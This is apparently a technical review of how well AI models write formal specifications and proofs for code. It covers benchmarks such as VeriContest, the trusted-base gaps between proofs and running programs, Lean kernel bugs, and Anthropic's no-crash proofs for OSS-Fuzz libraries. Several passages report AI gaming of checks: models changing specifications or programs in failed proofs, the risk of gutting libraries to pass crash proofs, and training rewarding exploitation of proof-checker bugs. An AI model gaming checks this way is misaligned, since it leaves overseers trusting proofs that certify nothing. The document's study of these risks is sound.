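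| Study | Tasks | Best result reported | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 Codeforces problems | 77.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,494 LeetCode problems | 47.0% | GPT-5 mini |
| Chen and colleagues | 500 project issues | 20.2% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Yang and colleagues | 164 HumanEval tasks | 28.05% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Zhang and Zhai | 210 Python functions | 17% | GPT-5 |
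| Zhang and Zhai | 210 Java functions | 43% | GPT-5 |

These scores are not comparable with one another or with LeetProof's 97.4%. The models in the Codeforces study could run the verifier and revise their work for up to 75 minutes per problem, and Verina's tasks are simpler. None of the studies used the newest models, which may do better.

The 28.05% score depends as much on finding proofs as on writing specifications. When Yang and colleagues gave the same model specifications that experts had written and reviewed, it could prove for only 30.49% of the tasks that the specifications accepted all the right outputs. A model that wrote specifications as good as the experts' might therefore not have scored much higher than 28%.

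On self-contained problems, the specifications were more often too weak than too strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted every correct case on 88.1% of the LeetCode problems but rejected every incorrect case on only 52.8%, so testing correct cases alone would have overstated their quality. In the Codeforces study, GPT-5.3 Codex's score fell from 76.6% on correct cases alone to 57.8% when Agarwal and colleagues added incorrect ones. On the project issues, the specifications were more often too strong, rejecting correct behaviour.

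Asking a model to review a specification is not a good substitute for testing it. GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications that it had written and that the tests had shown to be wrong.

A model may also be able to solve a problem that it cannot specify. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex had solved, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. Part of the gap may come from invalid inputs. These benchmarks fail a specification that allows an invalid input, but an ordinary program never has to deal with one. Chen and colleagues analysed two models and found that mistakes about the type or range of values made up about half of the failed cases on LeetCode problems. A precondition that allows too many inputs won't cause a verifier to accept a wrong program, though it may prevent a right one from passing. So the low scores probably exaggerate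 how often a faulty specification would lead a verifier to accept wrong code.

Even imperfect specifications can be useful. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each LeetCode problem, along with a specification and five test inputs. Choosing a program at random solved 71.2% of the problems, while choosing the one that best satisfied the specification solved 73.9%. *Intent Formalization* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, in which postconditions written by models caught one bug in eight.

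## What a proof leaves out of the running program

Even if the specification is exactly what the user wanted and the proof is valid, the program can still fail when it runs, because the proof is about the program inside a mathematical model that the real machine may not match. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running program. It usually includes the verifier, the compiler, the assumptions about libraries and the model of the hardware.

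The trusted base, meaning everything a proof relies on but doesn't prove, can be much smaller than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of libsignal, the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, which nobody needs to read because Lean's kernel checks them. But the result also relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, and the kernel can't check whether those match the real world.

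### Time and memory

Proving that a loop ends does not limit how long it runs, so the Backspace program that tries every combination could pass a verifier even if the specification were perfect. On a string of 60 letters, at a billion combinations a second, it could run for more than 36 years. The judge's time limit would stop it, but an ordinary test would catch it only if the tester used a long string and set a time limit.

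Many verifiers also treat memory as unlimited. One of the Lean programs for the largest-number task calls itself once for each number, so a list of 100,000 numbers needs about 100,000 nested calls. The proof covers lists of any length, but the same design in Python would crash on a list of about 1,000 numbers because Python limits nested calls by default. The Python version would pass all three short tests from the start, but a judge would report a runtime error on the first long list.

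A specification can limit the number of steps a program takes, and a proof can then also show that the program stays within that limit. The time in seconds would still depend on the machine.

### Numbers

A Dafny proof of binary search would not catch the overflow bug from Java's library, because Dafny's ordinary integers never overflow. A judge would probably miss it too, because triggering it takes an array of about a billion 32-bit numbers, which fills about 4 gigabytes, and the Backspace problem allows only 256 megabytes. Verus rules out such overflows by requiring a proof that each calculation stays within the range of Rust's integers.

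Runtime Verification, a formal-methods company, found an overflow while rewriting some C code from an operating-system kernel in Rust. The C code calculates a buffer's size by multiplying bits per pixel, width and height, then dividing by 8. For an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels at 32 bits each, the product is 3.2 billion. The largest signed 32-bit number is about 2.1 billion, so the product can wrap round to a negative number.

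The engineers found this by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Their fuzzer gave each input to both versions and compared the results. The mismatch also depended on a compiler setting. The kernel's build uses an option that makes the wraparound well defined, but the engineers had compiled their test copy without it, so the compiler optimised the code differently. A proof about the C code would also need to assume the right option.

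Decimal numbers cause similar trouble because computers usually store only about 16 significant digits. Adding $10^{16}$, 1 and $-10^{16}$ in that order gives 0, since $10^{16}+1$ rounds back to $10^{16}$. A proof that treated the values as exact real numbers would show that the sum is 1. A judge's checker would reject the 0, but only if a test contained numbers like these.

### Compilers, translations and libraries

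Most verifiers read source code, but the processor runs machine code produced by a compiler. A compiler bug can therefore make a program misbehave even when its source code is correct. Tests can catch this because they run the compiled program, but only if an input reaches the affected part. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor mentions a compilation error in an old version of the Linux kernel that might have let attackers gain extra privileges.

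One remedy is to prove the compiler correct, as was done for the C compiler CompCert. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts that proof at eight times the length of the compiler. Another remedy is to prove properties of the machine code directly, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family in most PCs. Proofs about machine code need a model of the processor instead, and x86 is harder to model than simpler designs.

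Some proofs are further removed from the running program because they concern a copy of it written in the verifier's language. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise a software kit in Lean. The exercise produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that a checked proof covers only its own formal model and specification. If the Lean copy handles some input differently from the real code, the proof can't reveal the difference, but running both on the same inputs might.

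Automatic translation reduces this risk but adds its own assumptions. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes tools that translate Rust programs into Lean. The resulting proofs do not cover memory safety, for which the tools rely on the Rust compiler's checks.

Programs also call library functions, and a proof usually assumes that those functions do what their specifications require. This assumption is still mostly unproven for Rust's standard library, which has about 34,000 functions. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that contributors had verified 989 of them, about 3%, against formal contracts. They had also verified that 11,970 automatically generated harnesses (small programs that call a function) were free of certain kinds of undefined behaviour, a weaker result. An ordinary test runs the real library, so it can expose a false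 assumption if it calls the function in a way that triggers the fault.

### Threads, hardware and the verifier

Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. A proof that considers each thread alone would miss this error. A test might also miss it, even over thousands of runs, because the error depends on timing. A judge's time and memory limits would catch it only if it also made the program hang or use too much memory.

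Proofs normally assume that the processor carries out every instruction as the model describes. A test on a faulty machine might catch a fault that occurs every time, but probably not a rare one. *LAPSE* (2026) removes part of the assumption for one type of processor. Its proofs about machine code allow for the hardware skipping an instruction.

The verifier can also be wrong. In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that a small, verified proof checker makes it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted. Two faults in Lean the next year showed that this was too optimistic, at least for deliberate attempts.

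Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When the requested piece is one byte long and starts at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. Lean can use either result in a proof, and together they imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. That contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A member of the Lean team proposed a fix about 90 minutes after the report.

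The other fault was in the kernel. On 25 July 2026, someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), which hosts security announcements, both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Three days later, a programmer traced the "disproof" to a kernel bug. The exploit would have shown neither of two usual warning signs, because it used no `sorry` and Lean listed no axioms for it.

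An ordinary proof is unlikely to accidentally trigger a bug that makes the proof checker accept false proofs. But training that rewards a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for finding such a bug. Tests are a useful backup, since a false proof doesn't change what the program does.

### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so they had already been tested far more than most code.

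Each library in OSS-Fuzz has at least one fuzz harness, which passes generated bytes to some of the library's functions. Fuzzing can establish that the harness didn't crash on the inputs tried. Anthropic and Theorem wanted to prove that it would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique by fuzzing researchers in Singapore, describe how the method works:

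1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour, where it might otherwise carry on silently.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and Linux processes, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
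4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

The last step lets the model cheat by rewriting a library to do so little that it cannot crash. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing.

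The theorem states that the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion, for every permitted input, memory layout and response that the modelled operating system can give. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the model has a single thread, a fixed memory budget and no separately loaded libraries. Claude proved the theorem for 239 harnesses but could not prove it for others, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those it could not prove.

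The work took a few weeks. A typical proof had about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report from OpenNET, puts the total at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. Lim and colleagues contrast this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about 20 person-years to verify. But the seL4 proof covered what the kernel does, which is much more than the absence of crashes. Lim and colleagues also say that the token cost of writing the proofs still has to come down.

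While attempting the proofs, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs, some of which Anthropic says had escaped detection for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Others occurred only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to generate. These libraries were already being fuzzed continuously, so the bugs are good evidence that proof attempts can find faults that extensive testing misses.

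For most of the libraries, though, the proofs cover security properties, not full functional correctness. A decompression library that always returned an empty file could satisfy the basic theorem, because it would never crash. Some harnesses also check that compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original, or make other extra checks, and the proofs for those harnesses cover these checks too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

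Two smaller parts of the project came closer to functional correctness. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for about 850, all in known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed any differences that came from the formal description itself.

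In line with the model, the proofs do not cover threads, dynamic linking (loading libraries when the program starts) or hardware faults. They apply only to the exact program the compiler produced. A version for an x86 laptop contains different machine code, so a proof about the RISC-V version does not automatically carry over to it.

Lim and colleagues object mainly to the harnesses, which usually make one fixed series of calls. Their example is an invented library with functions to open, read and close a file. The read function should copy no more than the bytes that remain, but it uses the file's total size as the limit. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the two numbers are equal, so the proof succeeds. But if another program reads a 64-byte file in steps of 40 bytes, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. A test that read twice with memory checks enabled would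 catch this.

Their solution is a harness that turns its input into any legal series of calls. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. The proofs will be harder, because the series can be of any length and each call may depend on what earlier ones did.

### What testing has found in verified software

In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a study of compilers that included CompCert. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, which they compiled with several compilers and ran. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

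Testing found bugs in the CompCert compiler, but none in the stages with a proof, even after about six years of processor time. The same stages in the other compilers did contain bugs. Some of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. Two more came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that did not exist on the real machine.

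For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code connecting the proved part to resources such as the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the proved protocols. The researchers then built a testing toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 automatically, so ordinary testing could find most of these bugs once someone knew where to look.

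A more recent case is lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having a Claude agent attack it. To avoid discouraging the agent, kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing in the files showed the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files by hand.

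After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory faults in the Lean application code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives trusted the file size written in the archive. A 156-byte file claiming to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. This part had no proofs.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, could reserve too little memory. It added 24 bytes to the requested size, and for a request of $2^{64}-1$ bytes the sum wrapped round to 23. The program could then write far past the end of that space.

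The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the bug also affected other Lean programs. Version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, fixed it (Lean, 2026).

The clean result for the application code is encouraging, but the proofs may be only part of the reason for it. Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs that have no theorems about them. The agent's tools mainly detected crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a wrong output that caused neither.

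Fuzzers have also found bugs in partly verified systems by testing properties that the proofs did not address. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces a short certificate that anyone can check without rerunning the program. Most proofs about these machines concern whether a machine could issue a valid certificate for a false result. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports seven new bugs of other kinds, such as failure to certify a valid run, in three of these machines, SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, describes earlier proofs that established strong security properties for parts of one version of SP1 but did not cover the whole machine.

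## Competition problems that require a judge's acceptance and a proof

Testing and proof are easiest to compare when both apply to the same program, as they do for every problem in the VeriContest benchmark. Xie and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026 and revised it in November. It has 1,006 problems, 722 from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces. Each comes with a formal specification, a Rust program that the problem's own judge accepted, and a Verus proof that the program meets the specification.

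### Four checks on each problem

In LeetCode problem 34, the program receives a sorted list of numbers and a target. It must return the target's first and last positions, counting from 0, or [-1, -1] if the target isn't there. For the list [5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10] and the target 8, the right answer is [3, 4]. Four separate checks apply to a problem like this in VeriContest:

| Check | What it covers | What can get past it |
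|---|---|---|
| The judge runs the program | Right outputs, within the time and memory limits, on the hidden tests | A fault that no hidden test triggers |
| Verus checks the proof | Agreement with the specification on every input it permits | A slow program, or a faulty specification |
| Experts read the specification | Whether it means the same as the problem statement | A missing clause that nobody notices |
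| The postcondition runs on wrong outputs | Whether the postcondition is complete | A kind of wrong output that is not among the tests |

Two programs from the USA Computing Olympiad show how the first two checks differ. Both got full marks on the official tests, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, then made both fail using a model they had trained to find faults in contest programs.

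One program had to build a list that satisfied given minimum and maximum values. It used 0 to mean "no minimum given", although 0 was also a legal minimum. When the input required a list of one number with a minimum of 0, the program printed -1, meaning that no such list existed. A proof attempt against a correct specification would have failed because of this bug.

The other program sorted cows into groups and then ran an unnecessary loop of $c^2$ steps for each group of $c$ cows. For 200,000 identical cows, that meant 40 billion steps, far too many for the time limit. The program had produced no wrong output in thousands of small random tests, and a proof of functional correctness would not have caught the fault either. The judge is therefore VeriContest's only check on speed, and its tests may not include the worst case.

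### From accepted code to a sound specification

Xie and colleagues treat the proof as evidence about the specification as well as the program. If judge-accepted code provably meets a specification, they infer that the specification is sound, meaning not too strong. Write $P$ for the precondition, $Q$ for the postcondition and $F$ for the program. Verus has established:

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, F(x))$$

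If $F(x)$ is a correct output for every permitted input $x$, then $Q$ accepts at least one correct output for each one. This rules out some serious faults, such as a search specification that no output can satisfy when the target is missing.

If an input has several right outputs, a specification could still reject all of them except $F(x)$. This affects a minority of VeriContest's problems, since at least 914 of them need only an exact comparison with one expected output.

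A more basic problem is that the judge may have accepted a wrong program. Suppose the judge's tests for the largest-number task contain no list of only negative numbers, so the judge accepts the program that starts at 0, and that the postcondition requires "the largest number in the list, or 0 if that is larger". The program meets this specification on every list, and Verus would accept a proof of it. By the inference, the specification is sound, yet it rejects -1, the right answer for [-3, -1, -2], so the right program would fail to verify.

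Judges do accept wrong programs. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) examined 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems and found at least one wrong program for 43.4% of the problems. However, they found only 3,440 bugs in total. If each was in a different program, about 0.6% of the programs were wrong, or about six in a collection the size of VeriContest. The true rate could be higher, since they could count only the bugs they found. The judge's tests had run every line of code in 88.2% of the wrong programs, so a suite with full line coverage can easily miss a bug.

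Codeforces' tests have probably improved since the original contests. *Codehacks* (2025), a dataset of attacks on Codeforces programs, counts 393,382 successful hacks, and later submissions are also run on the inputs those hacks added. LeetCode users can report missing tests, and its issue tracker has a category for wrong or slow code that the judge accepted. JandroCastro (2024) filed one such report, *Better test cases for Remove Duplicates from Sorted Array exercise*, and LeetCode's support team asked for an input on which the accepted code should have failed.

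The proof also provides some protection against the judge's mistakes. If the specification is right, a wrong program cannot have a valid proof, however weak the hidden tests are. A wrong program can therefore remain in VeriContest only if the specification is also wrong on the inputs where the program fails. That should be rarer than a judge's mistake alone, because experts compare the specification with the problem statement. But the two errors may not be independent, since somebody struggling to prove a subtly wrong program might adjust the specification until the proof succeeds.

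### Tests with proved inputs and deliberately wrong outputs

The benchmark has its own tests, separate from the judges' hidden ones. A typical problem has about 270 positive cases, which pair an input with a correct output, and about 2,600 negative cases, which pair an input with an incorrect one.

A language model writes a generator for the inputs, along with a proof that everything it produces satisfies the precondition. If $G(s)$ is the input that the generator makes from the random settings $s$, Verus checks that:

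$$\forall s.\; P(G(s))$$

A generator for problem 34 might insert, remove or change numbers, but Verus would reject it if any setting could produce an unsorted list. This check is stronger than the validators in CodeContests+, which check one input at a time and may contain mistakes. But the check still depends on the precondition $P$, so if $P$ wrongly excluded lists with one number, no valid generator could produce them. The model also writes generators aimed at likely mistakes, such as mishandled duplicates or an error at the maximum size.

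The right outputs come from the accepted program. For the negative cases, Xie and colleagues use mutation at three levels, aiming for ten negative cases per positive one:

1. A model writes five subtly broken versions of the program, each with a different kind of mistake, such as a wrong starting value or a missing edge case. The researchers keep a version only if it passes some of the positive tests and fails others, then collect its wrong outputs.
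2. A tool called cargo-mutants makes small automatic edits to the code, such as swapping an operator, and the researchers collect the wrong outputs from those versions too.
3. If there are still too few cases, a script alters the right outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number, reversing a list or dropping its last item.

On the largest-number task, the first method could produce the program that starts at 0. That program's output on [-3, -1, -2], which is 0, would become a negative case. A postcondition without the clause "the result is in the list" would accept this output and therefore fail.

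These tests are reliable only if the accepted program is correct. If the judge had accepted the program that starts at 0, the positive case for [-3, -1, -2] would list 0 as the right output. The script could then subtract 1 and list -1, the real answer, as a wrong output. The faulty specification with "0 if that is larger" would pass both cases, and a correct specification would fail both.

### Running the postconditions

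Verus specifications are logical statements, which a computer can't normally run. Xie and colleagues wrote Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into a Rust program that returns true or false. For instance, a clause about every position in a list can become a loop over the positions. The program should return true on every positive case and false on every negative one.

Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those (7.0%) were incomplete. The other 152 used features it could not handle, such as a "for every" with no upper limit. Two experts read those 152 and found that 13 (8.6%) were incomplete. Harder problems were more likely to need this manual review.

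LeetCode problem 34 is a good example of an incomplete specification, because an early version accepted the output [-9, -8]. Most of the clauses in the published specification are conditional:

- If the target is not in the list, the result is [-1, -1].
- If the first entry is -1, the target is not in the list.
- If the first entry is 0 or above, it is the target's first position.
- If the second entry is 0 or above, it is the target's last position.
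- Either both entries are -1 or neither is.

For the list [5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10] and the target 8, the output [-9, -8] satisfies all five clauses, although neither number is a position in the list. The first clause does not apply because 8 is in the list. The next three do not apply because the output's entries are neither -1 nor at least 0. The last clause holds because neither entry is -1. The published specification excludes this output with two more clauses, which require each entry to be either -1 or at least 0.

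Without those clauses, a program that returned [-9, -8] whenever it found the target could have had a valid proof. Any judge would reject that program. But the judge and Verus had checked only a program that never returns such numbers, so neither could expose the gap in the specification, which was found through a wrong output from another source.

Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, about 13% of the benchmark. In the main construction phase, at least two experts had reviewed each problem, spending an average of about seven minutes on it, and those reviews led to 45 of the corrections. The other 87 came from Post2Exe and further manual checks, so the first reviews had caught only about a third of the faults eventually found.

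One of the later corrections was to a task about making burgers. Large burgers need four slices of tomato and small ones need two, and every burger needs one slice of cheese. The program must return how many burgers of each size would use up all the ingredients, or an empty list if that is impossible. The specification allowed the program to return two numbers only if the ingredients could be used up, but did not require it to return two numbers whenever they could. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore have satisfied it. As in LeetProof's specification for rotated lists, the fix was to replace "implies" with "if and only if". Two experts had initially disagreed about whether this specification was faulty.

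Agarwal and colleagues test Verus specifications in a similar way, but first ask Verus to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each case. They run the specification as code only if Verus can't decide. Their wrong outputs come mostly from hacked programs, so they reflect real mistakes, but there are far fewer of them, a median of 29 per problem. VeriContest's negative cases are artificial, and the HumanEval experiment suggested that planted bugs can be a poor substitute for real ones. The remaining specifications could therefore still have gaps, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

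### Which problems made it into the benchmark

VeriContest contains only problems that Xie and colleagues managed to verify. They screened 3,106 LeetCode problems and kept 722, or 23%. They excluded most of the rest before attempting a proof, usually because the problem needed complicated data structures or Rust features that Verus does not support. They attempted 953 and ran out of time or budget on 231. From Codeforces, they screened 548 problems, attempted 407 and verified 284.

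Of the 354 problems that were attempted but could not be verified, 159 required a proof that an answer was the best possible. A program that finds the cheapest route may be short and fast, but its proof must show that no route is cheaper. The judge only has to compare the program's answer with a stored one.

This makes the benchmark easier than the sites it draws on. Hard problems are 23.7% of the LeetCode pool but only 8.4% of the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. It also means every task has a known proof, so a model's failure can't be due to an impossible specification.

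### How models scored

Xie and colleagues tried ten models on the current version, with one attempt at each task. For "code", the model receives the problem in words, and its program must pass each of the benchmark's positive tests within a second. For "specification", it receives the same description, and its preconditions and postconditions must match the reference. For "proof", it receives the reference specification and the accepted program. "All three" requires the model to produce everything from the description alone.

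| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 27.24% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 22.56% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 17.30% | 13.52% | 3.48% |

The lower scores partly reflect the models' unfamiliarity with Verus. Syntax errors caused 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failures on specifications and were the largest cause of failed proofs for every model. In another 36% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs, it had changed the specification or the program, which the rules forbid. On a sample of 200 problems, allowing more rounds of repair raised GPT-5.5's success rate on proofs from 14.5% after one round to 48.5% after ten.

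Giving a model the specification could also make its code slower. When the models received both the description and the specification, 42 of Claude Opus 4.7's programs and 24 of GPT-5.5's ran out of time, which almost never happened with the description alone. Xie and colleagues think the models copied each "for every" in the specification into the program as a loop instead of looking for a faster method.

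Two attempts at problem 34 show why the benchmark checks all three parts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search that passed every test, and Verus accepted its proof. But the postcondition required only that the result contain two numbers, so the proof added almost nothing to the tests. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, but Verus rejected the proof because it did not properly connect the list's sorted order to the loop invariant. Anyone who looked only at the test results and Verus's result would have preferred the first attempt.

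### Lean proofs for every problem

In October 2026, the company Asymptotic reported Lean proofs for the whole benchmark. It used Rust-Prover, a tool it built and also uses to verify customers' code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* describes how the tool restates each Verus specification in its own format, translates the Rust program and the specification into Lean, and turns the result into theorems for AI agents to prove. Some specifications produce more than one theorem, so the 1,007 problems in the benchmark's September version gave 1,325 theorems.

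Claude Opus 5.5 proved all the theorems in about 35 hours, with three agents working at once. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Lean's kernel checked every proof, and the agents could not change the theorems or add axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

One problem asks for the digits of a whole number in reverse, or 0 if the result does not fit in 32 bits. The program repeatedly moves the last digit of one number, `cur`, to the end of another, `res`. For 123, the pair goes through these values:

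$$(123, 0) \to (12, 3) \to (1, 32) \to (0, 321)$$

The agent's invariant was that neither `cur` nor `res` is negative and that continuing from their current values always leads to the expected answer, here 321. At the end `cur` is 0, so `res` must be that answer. The agent wrote the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in roughly two minutes.

### Checking the translations

Since the theorems concern translated programs and restated specifications, Asymptotic also checked both against the originals. It ran the restated specifications on VeriContest's tests, requiring them to accept every positive case and reject every negative one. This check succeeded for 658 of the 1,007 problems. Among the rest, some tests could not finish, some specifications contained a "for every" condition that the software could not evaluate, and 44 problems had no tests.

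AI agents compared restated specifications with the originals where the tests could not. In two groups totaling 178 specifications, the agents reviewed a sample of 20 from each, so neither tests nor reviews covered the other 138. The reviews found no faults. That is encouraging, but a sample of 40 would contain none about one time in 20 even if 7% of the specifications were faulty.

Asymptotic tested the translated programs for only 105 problems. It ran the Lean versions on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. For the other 900 or so problems, whether the two versions match depends on the translation software being correct.

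Another 27 problems needed changes before the tool could handle them. In 17, the engineers replaced text characters with bytes, which is harmless because those problems allow only basic English characters. In others, they split lists of pairs into two lists or replaced hash maps with ordinary lists. They also rewrote two programs, one of which used a decimal square root. They gave evidence for each change, such as a comparison with the old code on many inputs.

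These changes probably preserved the outputs. But in 26 of the 27 problems they altered the program itself, so Lean checked a proof about a different version from the one the judge had accepted. This matters most for speed, because the judge's verdict applies only to the original, and replacing a hash map with a list can make a program much slower.

### Why the success rate rose so much

Asymptotic compares its result with older scores for GPT-5.5, including 13.95% on proofs and 92.18% on code. These scores come from an earlier version of VeriContest, which had 946 problems in its main set. The current scores differ only slightly for proofs but more for code and specifications.

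The move from about 14% to 100% doesn't measure the advantage of Lean over Verus, because the model, the number of attempts and the tools all changed as well. To separate some of these effects, Asymptotic also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs:

| | GPT-5.5 in Verus | Opus 5.5 in Verus | Opus 5.5 in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,006 problems | 50 problems | 1,325 theorems |
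| Official checks allowed | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Extra help | None | None | Lean between checks, the description, worked examples and other accepted proofs |
| Accepted at the first check | 13.82% | 36% | 71% |
| Accepted in the end | 13.82% | 98% | 100% |

Opus 5.5, a newer model, proved 49 of the 50 in Verus with up to ten attempts, at a median cost of $0.92. It therefore did almost as well without Lean or Rust-Prover. The result is more believable because it is not especially flattering to the company that built the tool.

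However, Opus 5.5 may have been trained on some of the answers. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been on GitHub since May 2026, before the model came out. Xie and colleagues found very little overlap between their benchmark's proofs and a large collection of public Rust code. But that collection dates from 2022, so the comparison cannot show whether newer models trained on the published benchmark.

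The Lean proofs are less open to this objection, because none existed before Asymptotic's run. A model might still remember a useful invariant from a Verus proof. The reference proof for the digit-reversing program uses nearly the same invariant as the agent's proof. Asymptotic did not show the agent that proof, but the model could have seen it in training. Even then, the agent had to write a new proof that Lean would accept.

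Cheaper models also did well. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest reasoning setting, proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus longest. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost of that run was $643, which excludes some sessions that had no cost record. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, proved none of the theorems it tried from a sample of ten, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every reasoning setting except the lowest.

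Every program already had a Verus proof, so Asymptotic's run is better evidence about the cost of proofs than about whether these programs are correct. The new proofs rely on Lean's kernel and the translation software instead of Verus and its solver. Asymptotic did not attempt the 354 problems that Xie and colleagues had failed to verify, which would be a harder test. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the agents did not have to decide what the programs should do. Asymptotic does not yet know how well the results will carry over to customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

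## Repository patches checked by hidden tests and by proof

A contest problem defines the allowed inputs and correct outputs, but a bug report usually describes one thing that went wrong, and the developer has to work out what the code should do instead. The fix may also involve several files and call functions that nobody has proved correct. *Vero* points out that proofs in a large project depend on one another, so changing one function can invalidate proofs in many other files.

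*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) attached formal specifications and proofs to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Amrollahi and colleagues had formalised only six SWE-bench bugs, all by hand, including the faulty derangement function. The 500 issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, and nearly half are from Django, a framework for building websites. The developers' median fix adds four lines and removes two, all in one file. Typically, one hidden test checks whether the bug is gone, and about 50 others check that everything else still works.

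AI agents formalised each issue separately in Nagini, Velvet and Lean. Nagini verifies Python code annotated with preconditions and postconditions, and Velvet is a small programming language inside Lean. Both rely on a solver, whereas in Lean itself an agent writes each proof. For comparison, a fourth version sets out the requirements in structured English, with nothing to prove.

### A bug in Matplotlib, step by step

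Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. When it drew certain histograms as outlines, it sometimes cut off part of the plot because it calculated the axis limits from a simplified outline with some points removed. For example, if an outline went through (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 0), and simplification removed the middle point, the vertical axis would not extend to the peak at 5.

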